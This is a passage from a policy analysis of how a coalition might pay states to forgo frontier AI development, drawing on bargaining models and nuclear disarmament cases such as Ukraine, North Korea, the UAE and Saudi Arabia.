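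Paying everything at the start also fails, because the follower can take the money and race. Stafford and Trager note that this would not be a problem if some authority could enforce the contract. Escrow might be a partial substitute. The leader would deposit the whole sum with a third party, which would release a share each year after inspectors confirmed that the follower was keeping its promise. The leader could not stop paying once the follower became harmless, and the follower could not collect early. Both would have to trust the third party, and the leader would have to raise the whole sum before receiving any restraint.

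Technology sharing avoids these problems by keeping the follower close enough to threaten the leader. A follower two units behind stays two units behind, so the leader has the same reason to honor the deal in the tenth year as in the first. But if the race resumed, it would be no less likely to be close than before the deal. The agreement would preserve some of the risk it was meant to lower, because that risk gives the leader a reason to keep sharing.

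The danger may grow even if the gap between leader and follower stays constant. In Gan's joint pause, computing power keeps growing while capabilities stand still. A follower that would need 12 months to catch up in secret at the start of the pause would therefore need only 8.6 if it started a year in, and 5.7 if it started after two years. This leaves the leader less time to respond, so both must spend more on monitoring. After about 19 months, the necessary monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them. Halving the cost of monitoring would delay that point to about 32 months.

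Gan also attributes 81 percent of the follower's initial progress to knowledge spreading from the leader, though this share is implied by the model and nobody has measured it. Halving the rate of spread would lengthen the catch-up time from 12 months to almost 15. A leader that deliberately shared its research would shorten the catch-up time, leaving itself less time to respond if the follower cheated.

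Access to models through an API is between cash and technology as an inducement, but probably closer to cash. The recipient can use a system without learning how to build one, so it keeps falling behind. O'Keefe valued the supplier's ability to cut off access as a protection against defection, but the supplier could also use it once the recipient is too weak to matter. A recipient that foresaw this would value the offer less.

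### What a minor state could count on

A minor state has no chance of winning the race, which is the position a follower reaches at the end of a cash deal. A leader that broke its promise to pay a minor state would therefore face no new competitor. If it had promised $500 million a year for ten years, it could stop after the first payment, save $4.5 billion, and be no worse off in the race. Offering technology instead of cash wouldn't help, because keeping the gap between the two states constant preserves a threat to compete only if the weaker state posed one to begin with.

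In the model, a leader may go on sharing even with a follower that has no hope of catching up, because an accident in the follower's research could harm the leader. This assumes that every state doing research is equally likely to have an accident, however far behind it is. A state repeating work that the leader finished years ago is probably less dangerous, unless it is very careless. If the risk falls as a state lags further behind, the leader's only remaining reason to share with it weakens too. But if the danger begins at some fixed level of capability, even a state far behind could eventually pose enough risk of an accident to justify sharing.

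Paying at signing is safer for the leader with minor states than with strong ones, because a state that wasn't going to race won't take the money and race. A minor state choosing between $1 billion now and $500 million a year for ten years should probably take the billion, unless it expects the leader to keep paying into the third year. But the leader has less reason to offer the billion, since it wouldn't change what the state does.

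The main reason to expect leaders to keep such promises is reputation, which a model with only two states leaves out. A leader that broke its promise to one state might find others less willing to sign. How much this would protect a minor state depends on what others concluded from the broken promise. The United Arab Emirates would know that the leader was paying it because of the UAE's own chance of reaching the frontier, so it would learn little about its own deal from a broken promise to Saint Lucia.

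A treaty could make the connection explicit by treating a default against one member as a default against all. But few leaders would believe a threat by the Emirates to restart an expensive program on Saint Lucia's behalf. Small payments are still easier to promise credibly, because the less a leader saves by defaulting, the less its reputation has to be worth for it to keep paying. A leader may be able to credibly promise a minor state $20 million a year but not $2 billion.

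### When each side can hide its research

In the basic model, each state sees everything the other does. Stafford and Trager relax this assumption in two other versions. In one, the follower can do research in secret, but using its discoveries would reveal them, and an accident would expose it. Secrecy sometimes makes cheating profitable, in which case the leader refuses the deal from the start. The deal can survive if transformative AI is many rounds away, or if accidents are likely or costly, because the follower would spend years on research with little prospect of winning.

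In the other version, the follower can't see the leader's discoveries, so the leader hands over one unit on a fixed schedule. The deal can fail through bad luck alone. If the leader makes discoveries in 40 percent of rounds and owes a unit every three rounds, there is a 22 percent chance that it will discover nothing between two deliveries. After enough such stretches, it has no lead left to share. The follower can't tell bad luck from cheating, so the deal ends. In each version only one side's conduct is hidden, so neither covers the case where both can cheat.

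As in Gan's game, rivals that fear the same disaster may hold back without any payment. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can advance at full speed or keep to the slower pace of safety research. A disaster would end both firms' profits. The firms race if the danger is low, but if it is high, they can sustain restraint and cannot sustain permanent racing. In between, either is possible, and each firm's choice depends on how it expects the other to respond. In one example, a leader facing a rival determined to race earns 0.3396 by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing at once. A very small expected benefit from restraint by the rival could lead it to slow down instead.

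Secrecy also makes this kind of restraint harder. If safety research advances at half the firms' top speed, a firm that races undetected for a year gains a lead of half a year. Fudenberg and Koh find that, at moderate levels of danger, restraint fails if progress stays hidden for longer than a certain time. They suggest using outside evaluators to reveal progress sooner. They also think their results might apply to the United States and China. If so, inspections could sometimes secure restraint that a leader would otherwise have to pay for.

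### More followers, more leaders

The conclusion about hopeless followers becomes somewhat stronger with more than two states. Each additional rival lowers a weak state's chance of winning but not its research costs, so the weak state would drop out sooner. The problem with promises to weak states also remains, because more competitors don't make any one of them more threatening.

The Goldilocks deal is more fragile. The leader agrees to it largely because it guarantees the leader a win. If the United States paid France to stop, it would still have to race China, so French restraint would not guarantee a US win. Two leaders might also each wait for the other to pay, because both would benefit from having one fewer competitor. Roussel and colleagues similarly expect that more players would leave less room for restraint.

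A second leader could also offer similar technology without conditions. According to research by Rebecca Davis Gibbons that Stafford and Trager cite, most major nuclear suppliers began to require membership in nonproliferation agreements only after India's 1974 test had made the danger obvious. AI leaders would need to be similarly strict, including about models that anyone can download. A plausible entrant could use competing offers to demand more in return for restraint. The two leaders would not bid for a minor state's restraint, although they might compete for its votes or minerals.

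If the leader has to stop as well, the follower might even have to pay the leader. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a report on AI chips with built-in verification, consider an agreement between two blocs that is worth 1 to each. If winning the race would be worth 1.5 and racing carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, a bloc will sign if its chance of winning is below 74 percent. Aarne and Petrie think a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning might still join, but if winning is worth 1.5, the risk of catastrophe would have to be at least about 17 percent. If the risk were 10 percent, the follower would have to offer concessions that made the agreement worth at least 1.08 to the leader. Few states besides China have anything the United States would accept in return for giving up its lead.

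## How capability raises a state's price

A capable state can often get more than its reservation price. It can threaten to build a system that it would not otherwise build. It can also wait while other states give up their programs, which makes its own program more valuable. Its companies, engineers or generals may stand to lose from an agreement, and if the government needs their consent, it has to win something for them too.

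### Why odds alone understate the price

The state discussed earlier, with a 3 percent chance of reaching the frontier, shows how a threat works. It would not spend $20 billion to pursue an expected prize of $15 billion, so its reservation price is zero. But an attempt would cause $30 billion of expected harm to others, and the state would lose only $5 billion on balance. If its government announced that it was going ahead, a buyer might believe it and pay up to $30 billion to stop a project the state would never have pursued.

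A state with a 0.1 percent chance of success couldn't get paid by threatening to try. Its attempt would lose $19.5 billion and cause only $1 billion of expected harm, so a buyer would have little reason to believe the threat and even less reason to pay. Threats mainly help states just below the point where trying becomes worthwhile.

A state can raise its price by holding out, even if no state's odds of success change. Suppose three states each have a 30 percent chance of success, those that succeed split the prize equally, and one success is enough to cause the whole $1 trillion of harm. If the states drop out one at a time, the later ones face fewer competitors and so give up a larger expected prize.

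| Order of signing | Least the state would accept | Value of its restraint to others |
|---|---|---|
| First | $89.5bn | $147bn |
| Second | $107.5bn | $210bn |
| Third | $130bn | $300bn |

The last state to sign has a minimum price 45 percent higher than the first's, and its restraint is worth twice as much to the buyer. Each state would rather sign last, so all three might delay signing.

The buyer could declare the agreement void unless all three states sign. A state that refused would then be back in a race with two competitors, so the minimum payment it would accept would fall to $89.5 billion. But each state could also veto an agreement worth $657 billion to others, so it could demand much more than its minimum.

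The formula also assumes that a government can close a program at will. Payments usually go to a treasury, while investors and employees bear the losses. If they can block the deal, the government has to compensate them, which raises S, its cost of signing. Most minor states have no such lobby because they have no program.

### Three states with Soviet weapons

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had strategic nuclear weapons on their territory. The United States and Russia wanted all three to send the warheads to Russia and join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as non-nuclear states. None of the three had a working deterrent of its own, because Moscow still controlled the launch system, but they bargained very differently.

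Belarus's parliament voted to join the treaty in February 1993 without asking for money or guarantees. Budjeryn (2022), in *Non-Proliferation and State Succession*, attributes this partly to the 1986 Chernobyl accident, which contaminated about a fifth of the country, and partly to its leaders' willingness to rely on Russia. An American negotiator told Budjeryn that persuading Belarus was like "kicking open an open door." The United States rewarded Belarus in July 1993 with an initial $59 million for disarmament and related projects.

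Kazakhstan tried to bargain but soon gave way. In early 1992, its president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, called the country a temporary nuclear state, noting that the Soviet Union had tested a bomb there in 1949. He asked the United States to promise immediate help if anyone attacked. The United States refused. Nazarbayev was also hoping for a large investment from Chevron, and that May he committed Kazakhstan to disarm. But its parliament did not vote to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty until December 1993, because the government wanted to be sure of getting any concessions Ukraine won. Two months later, the White House (1994) announced an increase in aid from $91 million to over $311 million, plus another $85 million. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Pledges $400 Million to Kazakhs* (1994) reported that the increase was conditional on Kazakhstan's willingness to dismantle its warheads.

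Ukraine held out longest. It claimed to own the weapons as an heir to the Soviet Union, and wanted compensation and protection from Russia. In November 1993, its parliament approved START I, the treaty that cut American and Soviet strategic arms, but on conditions that suggested Ukraine had to eliminate only 42 percent of its warheads. The three governments reached a deal in January 1994, which Pifer (2011), in *The Trilateral Process*, describes in detail:

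- Russia would supply reactor fuel to compensate Ukraine for the uranium in its strategic warheads. The first shipments would contain 100 tons of low-enriched uranium, and Ukraine would hand over at least 200 warheads in the same ten months.
- The United States would provide at least $175 million for dismantling weapons. By March, it planned to give Ukraine $700 million altogether, including economic aid.
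- Russia would write off some of Ukraine's energy debt to pay for smaller, tactical warheads that Ukraine had already returned. The two governments later settled on $400 million to $520 million.
- The United States, Russia and Britain would give Ukraine security assurances once it joined the treaty.

The table compares the American aid with the number of strategic warheads in each country.

| State | Strategic warheads | Parliament voted to join | American aid | Aid per warhead |
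|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belarus | 81 | February 1993 | $59m | $730,000 |
| Kazakhstan | About 1,410 | December 1993 | $396m | $280,000 |
| Ukraine | About 1,900 | November 1994 | $700m | $370,000 |

These prices are very rough, because the packages cover different periods and include general economic aid. Still, Ukraine doesn't seem to have won much more American money per warhead by holding out. Its clearest gains were the debt relief and the written assurances. The debt relief cost Russia less than its face value, since American officials thought Ukraine would probably never have been able to pay. Ukraine did most of the bargaining for the assurances, but Belarus and Kazakhstan received the same ones in December 1994.

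Ukraine also had the most to bargain with. *Denuclearization Again?* (Budjeryn and Sinovets 2018) cites a 1993 study in which Ukrainian scientists concluded that the country could be enriching uranium within five to seven years. Unlike Kazakhstan, Ukraine could already build long-range missiles. But Ukraine feared Russia far more than Belarus did, and that alone might explain much of the difference in their demands. Three cases are too few to separate the effect of a state's capability from the effect of its reasons for wanting a weapon.

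Few Ukrainian leaders wanted a permanent nuclear force. Most thought owning the weapons entitled Ukraine to fair payment and continued attention from the West. President Kravchuk stopped sending tactical warheads to Russia in early 1992, and American officials correctly guessed that he was seeking leverage. Ukraine could therefore charge for giving up a nuclear option it did not intend to use, much like the state with 3 percent odds in the example.

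### How Ukraine gained leverage

Being the last to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty helped Ukraine. Russia had refused to bring START I into force until Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had all joined, so Ukraine could hold up arms cuts that Washington badly wanted. Belarus and Kazakhstan's decisions to join "focused all attention on Ukraine," according to an American official quoted in The National Interest's *Deceit, Dread, and Disbelief*. Russia's condition put pressure on Ukraine to join, but it also gave Ukraine a veto over the cuts. An all-or-nothing AI agreement would give each plausible entrant the same kind of veto.

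American diplomats also raised the price. Pifer and Budjeryn both suggest that Washington, by focusing so heavily on the weapons in 1992 and 1993, taught the new governments how valuable those weapons were. Leaders struggling with collapsing economies noticed that foreign delegations asked about the warheads first. A coalition that sent its most senior officials to every country with a national AI strategy could make the same mistake.

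Most of the domestic resistance came from Ukraine's parliament, where one faction tried to delay disarmament until the country had some other way of protecting itself. The missile industry also wanted to keep some of the weapons. A factory in Dnipropetrovsk had built 46 of the most modern missiles, and its former director, Leonid Kuchma, argued for keeping them as prime minister, though he later completed the deal as president. Budjeryn and Sinovets report that the industry mostly cared about keeping its production lines busy. Once it expected to lose the missiles, it supported joining the treaty because membership would help it enter the civilian space market.

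An AI agreement might need to leave other work for a national AI company that has to cancel its frontier model, such as selling specialized systems or running a monitored data center. That work would satisfy the company's engineers more easily than its investors, who may have invested for a chance at reaching the frontier. Cash paid to the government would help neither group unless the government passed it on.

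### What the assurances were worth

The assurances were pledges to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. American officials had assembled them mostly from commitments the United States had already made elsewhere. The officials avoided the English word "guarantee" because it implied a duty to defend Ukraine. The Ukrainian and Russian texts did use the equivalent of "guarantee," so the officials had the other two delegations confirm that it meant only "assurance."

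Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. By then, Ukraine had benefited from the fuel and debt relief, but the promise of secure borders failed when it was needed. The states that had offered these inducements still had the disarmament they wanted, since the last warheads had left in 1996 and Ukraine could not get them back.

Hoffman's *Assurances Are Not Guarantees* follows all three recipients of the assurances. Belarus let Russian troops invade Ukraine from its territory and accepted Russian nuclear weapons in 2023, saying that the West had broken its promises. Kazakhstan has avoided accusing Russia of violating the assurances and relies on careful diplomacy instead. In Ukraine, the share of people who want nuclear weapons rose from about 30 percent in 1994 to 73 percent in December 2024. Hoffman concludes that Washington should replace such assurances with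 binding commitments comparable to NATO's.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine probably raised the cash price of future deals. Suppose a state that could plausibly enter frontier AI would stay out for a package worth at least $130 billion to it. Before the invasion, it would have accepted $80 billion in cash and an assurance it valued at $50 billion. If Ukraine's experience halves the value of that assurance, the buyer must pay $105 billion in cash. The increase would be largest for governments that want frontier AI because they fear a rival.

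A binding alliance would be worth more to such a government but harder to get. American officials made the assurances to Ukraine nonbinding partly to avoid seeking Senate approval. The United States was unwilling to commit to military help for a country with the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal, so it may not do so for one that has only a promising AI laboratory.

### North Korea's freeze

In October 1994, North Korea agreed to freeze its own nuclear program under a deal with the United States called the Agreed Framework. According to the Congressional Research Service (2002), the promised benefits included heavy fuel oil and two light-water reactors with a combined capacity of 2,000 megawatts. The United States, South Korea and Japan set up a consortium to deliver them.

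The reactors would cost about $4.6 billion. NTI's *Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO)* reports that South Korea agreed to cover up to 70 percent and Japan the equivalent of $1 billion. The United States paid toward the oil, whose annual cost rose from about $30 million in 1995 to over $100 million. By November 2001, the consortium had delivered more than 2.9 million tons of oil.

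Work on the reactors went much more slowly. Workers broke ground in 1997 but did not pour concrete for the main buildings until August 2002. The first reactor was due in 2003, but the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance* puts the earliest realistic date at 2008. The partners argued over costs for years. After North Korea tested a missile in 1998, Congress temporarily cut the money for oil and Japan suspended its contribution. North Korea accused the United States of stalling and repeatedly threatened to leave.

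In the fall of 2002, American officials said that North Korea had admitted to a secret program to enrich uranium, a different route to a bomb than the plutonium made at the plants it had frozen. The consortium stopped the oil in November. North Korea announced in December that it would restart the frozen plants, expelled the inspectors on December 31, and declared ten days later that it was withdrawing from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In February 2005, it claimed to have built nuclear weapons. The consortium canceled the reactors in 2006 after spending $1.56 billion on them, of which South Korea had paid $1.13 billion.

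The buyers got a freeze on the plutonium plants that lasted about eight years. The freeze had some value, but North Korea kept working on the part of its program that inspectors weren't watching, much as the Mexican landowners enrolled some of their forest and cleared the rest. North Korea may also have had enough plutonium for at least one weapon before the freeze began.

The deal did limit the buyers' losses. They would not deliver the key nuclear components until inspectors had established what North Korea had done with its plutonium, so North Korea never received a working reactor. But this condition also meant that North Korea's largest reward was always years away.

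Ukraine's deal was sturdier than North Korea's because the two sides exchanged warheads and fuel on a monthly schedule. Either could stop if the other did, and each delivery left Ukraine with fewer weapons. North Korea kept its plants and could restart them soon after the oil shipments stopped.

An AI agreement could copy the Ukrainian schedule by paying a state for each batch of chips it moved to monitored facilities abroad. A state that only switched off a data center at home could switch it on again within days. Even after shipping out its chips, a state would still have its engineers and their knowledge, so AI restraint would probably never be as hard to reverse as Ukraine's disarmament.

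### Whether payment teaches others to build

The usual objection to such deals is moral hazard, the concern that more states will build a dangerous capability if doing so earns a payment. Suppose the state with 3 percent odds in the original example could raise them to 5 percent by investing $10 billion. Its project would then be worth $5 billion, so the investment would lose $5 billion. If a buyer paid exactly the new reservation price of $5 billion, the state would lose the same amount, so the deal would give it no extra reason to invest.

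But restraint by a state with 5 percent odds prevents $50 billion of expected harm. If buyer and seller split the gain evenly, the payment would be $27.5 billion, and the state would profit by $17.5 billion from becoming more dangerous. The moral hazard comes from paying more than the state's reservation price, as successful threats and holdouts force a buyer to do.

A state with nuclear latency, meaning the technical ability to build a nuclear weapon without having built one, can demand concessions in return for a promise to go no further. It must convince other governments both that it might build the weapon if they refuse and that it will stop if they agree. Greater capability makes the threat more credible, but may also make the promise harder to believe.

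Volpe (2017), in *Atomic Inducements*, nevertheless makes a case for "buying out" nuclear latency, suggesting that the United States may need new incentive packages, tailored to each country, to dissuade allies and partners from developing sensitive nuclear technology. A tailored offer might limit moral hazard by staying close to a country's reservation price. But it might also show every other ally how much the United States would offer to stop a new enrichment plant.

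The post-Soviet cases confirm that states notice what others receive. Kazakhstan delayed joining the treaty to get Ukraine's terms. Russia insisted on keeping its debt relief secret because it feared that other former Soviet republics would ask to be paid for the tactical weapons they had returned, so the three presidents settled the matter in private letters. But these demands came from states that already had weapons or had recently given them up, so they don't show that anyone started a program in order to sell it.

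The secrecy of the programs in Iraq, Libya and Syria is some evidence that those governments did not build them to bargain with. A government that wants to bargain with a program eventually has to reveal it, while one that wants a weapon has good reason to hide the work until it is finished. North Korea is harder to interpret because it received inducements for freezing one program and then pursued another, perhaps to bargain with that one too, or perhaps because it had always wanted the bomb.

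Those who favor inducements reply that refusing to offer them leaves the capability in place. Reardon's doctoral thesis, *Nuclear Bargaining* (2010), examined American efforts to stop nuclear programs in North Korea, South Korea and Libya. Inducements succeeded in all three, while sanctions succeeded only with South Korea, an ally, and led to escalation with the other two. Reardon argues that both tools work by strengthening people inside the country who favor a deal, and that threats from an enemy tend to weaken them.

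Three cases chosen by one researcher aren't enough to settle the matter, and North Korea counts as a success only if the deal is judged by the concessions it produced rather than by how it ended. Still, the plutonium plants were idle while the payments continued and restarted after the payments stopped, and an imperfect freeze may have been the only one available in 1994.

The reply is weaker when a state has no serious program yet. Refusing to pay Ukraine would have left about 1,900 strategic warheads in place, but a state that has only announced a national AI plan might never build anything, even if a coalition refused to pay it. The coalition could reduce the moral hazard by paying only for capability that existed before its offer, but it would then have nothing to offer genuine newcomers and would need another way to stop them.

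### China's price for slowing down

China is already building frontier AI, so it does not need to threaten to do so. It would also gain the most by continuing if the United States slowed down. In October 2026, after the heads of several American AI companies had called for slower development, Salib and Simon Goldstein proposed threatening to throttle trade, as mentioned earlier, because they expect China to reject permanent second place.

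Reardon found that sanctions led to escalation in both cases involving American adversaries, which is a reason for caution. China can also retaliate much more effectively than North Korea or Libya could. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* notes that China has already withheld critical minerals and magnets from the United States. A credible threat might reduce the inducements needed for a deal, but an exchange of threats could leave both governments less willing to accept inspections.

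Advanced chips are the most obvious inducement, but China may not value them very highly. The United States lifted its ban on selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China in January 2026. The Washington Times reported that, months later, the American commerce secretary testified that no sales had been completed and that Chinese policy was an obstacle. *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength*, a 2025 commentary in The National Interest, had already criticized Washington for offering the chips for little in return and said that China didn't want them. A government trying to build its own chip industry may think that importing chips would keep it dependent. If China did want the chips, they would help it catch up.

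Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction* criticizes the American government for "auctioning access to the highest bidder." Selling chips for revenue also makes them less useful as an inducement, because buyers get them without promising restraint.

China's agreement to a slowdown may therefore depend on where it stands relative to the United States at the end. If both countries stopped on the same day, the American lead would remain. They could instead agree to stop at the same level of capability, with the United States waiting several months for China to catch up. This would address China's objection without a large transfer of money, but the United States would have to give up the lead it has spent hundreds of billions of dollars building.

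Even then, China might suspect a trap. *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (Townhall, 2026) recounts a conversation in Beijing in which the columnist mentioned American and Soviet nuclear coordination, and a Chinese counterpart replied that it "did not end well for the Soviet Union." One remark in an opinion column is weak evidence of Chinese policy, but a government that associated arms control with its rival's victory would want more than an assurance in return for slowing down.

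### Middle powers

There is no documented case of a middle power winning better access to chips or models by threatening to build frontier AI, or by withholding something the AI supply chain needs. The nearest example is China's withholding of minerals, but China is one of the two leading AI powers. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have sought American chips, but they also have money and electricity to offer, so their access isn't clear evidence that threatening to build frontier AI works.

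This doesn't show that such threats would fail. Governments may have made them privately, and they have had little to gain from them because nobody has offered a middle power a large payment for restraint. The first such payment could give them a reason to make threats. Announcing a national AI program costs less than acquiring a nuclear arsenal, and the program is harder for outsiders to value than warheads that inspectors can count. A coalition preparing to buy restraint would do well to assess existing programs before it names a price.

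## Buying restraint early, before a state can build

The best reply to the selection problem is that a state's chances of reaching the AI frontier can change. A government that could not build a frontier model today might be able to in ten years, and an earlier promise not to build one would then prevent it from doing so. A coalition that pays only states that are already capable has to bargain with each new entrant after it has become dangerous and its restraint has become expensive. By signing up weak states now, the coalition might get the same restraint for very little.

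The reply assumes that some weak states will advance, and that those states will sign early and keep their word once doing so requires a sacrifice. Nuclear diplomacy offers some evidence on whether they will sign, because the United States has spent years asking countries to give up technology that many of them did not yet have.

### Why newcomers cost less

Volpe's case for "buying out" nuclear latency is mainly about timing. It concerns enrichment, which raises the share of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction, and reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. Both have civilian uses but can also produce material for the core of a bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows them under inspection, so the United States has had to discourage them in other ways.

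In 2004, President George W. Bush asked the leading nuclear suppliers to stop selling uranium enrichment and reprocessing technology to countries that lacked it, but they could not agree. The Obama administration instead asked individual countries to renounce both enrichment and reprocessing in return for American nuclear cooperation, a condition known as the gold standard. The United Arab Emirates and Taiwan accepted. Vietnam, Jordan, South Korea and Saudi Arabia resisted. By 2017, Volpe thought that sanctions on allies were too painful to use and that denying technology was becoming harder because France and Russia would sell reactors on looser terms.

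That left inducements, meaning large packages of political, economic and military assistance. Volpe expects them to work only at the earliest stage of technical development, before a country has built facilities that are hard or expensive to trade away. They would probably fail with the mature programs of Japan and South Korea, but they held promise for Saudi Arabia and Jordan.

Restraint is cheaper to buy early partly because the earlier price formula subtracts the cost of trying, and a state that has already spent that money has much less left to save by stopping. A state with a 5 percent chance of success would ask for $5 billion before it built its data centers and up to $25 billion afterward, even if its chance stayed the same. By then it would also have engineers and investors who might block a deal.

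South Korea has behaved as Volpe predicted. The Arms Control Association (2026) reports that the country's agreement with the United States left open a path to enrichment, and that President Trump dropped American opposition to that path in November 2025. The two governments are now negotiating the scope of a South Korean enrichment program.

### What the United Arab Emirates gave up

American law requires a formal agreement for major nuclear exports, called a 123 agreement after a section of the Atomic Energy Act. Article 7 of the UAE's agreement, reproduced in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government of the United States* (2009), bars the country from enriching uranium or reprocessing fuel on its territory. No American partner had accepted that obligation in a 123 agreement before. The UAE also had to give up its small quantities protocol, which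 exempted it from most inspections, and accept the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider powers to look for undeclared nuclear work. In return, the United States would allow exports of reactors, components and low-enriched fuel for 30 years.

The UAE gave up little at the time by accepting the ban. America's nuclear regulator described the country as at an early stage of developing the laws and technical infrastructure for nuclear power, and the Emirati government had already announced a policy of buying fuel abroad instead of making it. The two countries signed a version of the agreement without the ban in January 2009, then reopened the text to make that policy a legal obligation. When they signed the final version, the United States was partly rewarding the UAE for something it already meant to do, much like a forest program that pays an owner who has no plans to clear the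 land.

The ban mattered more in 2015, when a new international deal allowed Iran to enrich uranium. According to an Associated Press report in Arab News, the Emirati ambassador told Ed Royce, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, that the UAE "no longer felt bound" by its promise. The embassy replied that the government had not formally changed its views. Royce opposed the Iran deal and may have had reason to stress the remark. If he reported it accurately, a promise that the UAE had made in return for almost nothing would have required much larger inducements six years later. The UAE's agreement was still in force in 2026.

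### Why Saudi Arabia refused

Negotiations with Saudi Arabia lasted more than a decade, though it had looked like an equally good candidate. It had no power reactor, and the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation* notes that the country kept its own small quantities protocol until 2024. According to the Arms Control Association, the talks stalled because Saudi Arabia would neither renounce enrichment and reprocessing nor accept the Additional Protocol.

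The two neighbors probably expected to want different things. The UAE preferred to buy fuel, while Saudi Arabia planned to produce it for its own use and for export. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman also said in 2018 that if Iran developed a bomb, his country would follow suit "as soon as possible." An early offer can therefore have a selection problem of its own, because it appeals most to states that don't expect to want the technology later. A state that does expect to want it may demand a lot in return for restraint, even before it can build anything. The Saudi case only partly tests Volpe's idea, since the gold standard offers nuclear cooperation and Volpe had larger packages in mind.

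In July 2026, the two governments signed an agreement that dropped both American conditions. The Arms Control Association's account of the text includes these terms:

- **Enrichment:** The two countries will spend two years on a joint study. They may then agree in writing to allow enrichment, at first to no more than 5 percent uranium-235, which is enough for ordinary reactor fuel. A further study could raise the limit to 20 percent, and most of the work of reaching weapons grade is done by that point.
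- **Inspections:** A separate safeguards agreement takes the place of the Additional Protocol. International inspectors can visit the sites of US-Saudi cooperation at 24 hours' notice, but they do not appear to gain access to undeclared sites elsewhere.
- **Commerce:** Saudi Arabia agrees to work with "qualified suppliers," a category meant to favor American companies.

Menton (2026), in *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*, suggests that the study may only postpone the decision. The text does not oblige the United States to supply enrichment technology, and U.S. Energy Secretary Chris Wright has said there is no near-term reason to bring enrichment to a country without a reactor. But two confidential side letters may contain further terms. The Arms Control Association cites a Wall Street Journal report that if the study rules out an American-built plant, then after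 ten years Saudi Arabia could pursue enrichment alone or with another supplier.

The agreement was still under congressional review in early December 2026. It takes effect after 90 days of continuous session unless Congress blocks it. In September, House Democrats introduced a resolution to block it (Zengerle, *US Democrats look to stop Trump's Saudi nuclear deal*, 2026). On December 1, Senators Jeff Merkley and Ed Markey said they expected a vote on their own resolution within days (Zengerle, *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*, 2026). Trump could veto any such resolution, so opponents would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him.

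*Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), an analysis from the Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington, expects the nuclear agreement to enter into force later in December, but says the Democratic majorities elected in November could still make it difficult to carry out. Trump has insisted that Saudi Arabia first join the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognized Israel, but the agreement's text contains no such condition.

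### How a later deal can reopen an earlier one

The Saudi terms could weaken the Emirati promise. In a minute attached to the 2009 agreement, the United States confirms that its terms for the UAE "shall be no less favorable in scope and effect" than those it gives any other non-nuclear state in the Middle East. If another of these states gets better terms, the UAE can ask for the details and then for consultations on amending its own agreement "so that the position described above is restored."

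This does not release the UAE automatically. Both governments have to agree to any amendment, so the United States could consult and then refuse. But a refusal would leave the UAE with worse terms than the United States had confirmed it would get. Even if the study rules out enrichment, the UAE could argue that Saudi Arabia got better terms by avoiding the Additional Protocol. Menton and the Arms Control Association both raised the possibility of renegotiation in September 2026, though neither reported that the UAE had asked for it.

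States that sign early have good reason to want a clause guaranteeing equal treatment. Without one, a government may wait for fear that a more stubborn neighbor will get more for the same promise, as Kazakhstan feared Ukraine would. The clause removes that reason for delay, but it can be expensive for the buyer. If an AI coalition had paid ten states $4 billion each under such a clause, and then had to pay an eleventh $31 billion, it would owe the first ten another $270 billion in total. That prospect might make the coalition bargain harder with the eleventh state, though a similar clause did not stop the United States from offering Saudi Arabia more than it had offered the UAE.

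Equal treatment is even more of a problem when a later signatory's better terms include permission to build. Giving the UAE the Saudi terms would remove the ban that made the Emirati agreement valuable. Similarly, if an AI coalition let a late signatory run larger training projects, every earlier signatory could ask to do the same. The coalition would do better to guarantee early signatories equal payments but not equal exemptions.

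### Why a state's odds may rise during a halt

Weak states can be expected to advance in AI mainly because training a model to a given level of capability takes less computation each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic improvements cut the computation required to about a sixth each year. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

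If the computation needed to train a given model falls sixfold a year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would fall below 10^24, the ceiling in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, in about two years and seven months. Finke notes that a limit on computing power does not pause AI development as long as algorithms and data improve. Progress would probably slow during a halt, however, because Scher and colleagues would restrict research on algorithms, and because AI research itself depends on computing power, which Kaplan calls "perhaps the most important resource" for it.

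Cheaper training can also make an attempt worthwhile for a state whose odds have not improved. In the running example, an attempt costs $20 billion and is worthwhile for any state with more than a 4 percent chance of success. If half the cost is computing power and training becomes six times cheaper, the total falls to about $11.7 billion, and an attempt is worthwhile above a 2.3 percent chance. The state with 3 percent odds would then start to build.

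Better training methods do not help a follower catch up while the leaders use them too. If the leaders halt, followers have a fixed target. Suppose a country can put a thousandth as much computing power into a training run as the leaders can, and increases that amount by 50 percent a year. If the leaders' computing power grows 3.3-fold a year, Emberson's estimate for the whole world, the gap widens to more than ten thousandfold in three years. If the leaders stop, and the computing power needed to match their old level keeps falling to a sixth each year, the country reaches that level in a little over three years. If the requirement only halves each year, the country takes a little over six.

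A coalition should therefore estimate each state's odds with the agreement in force, because today's odds are based on a race that the agreement would end. The estimate would hardly change for Saint Lucia, but a country with money, electricity and good engineers that looks like a minor state now might become a plausible entrant because of the halt. The prize might also grow, as it does for any last holdout.

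These estimates also depend on how well the coalition controls chips. If it could keep new chips away from outsiders, the country in the example could not add 50 percent a year and might never catch up, so early promises would be less necessary.

### What an early promise is worth

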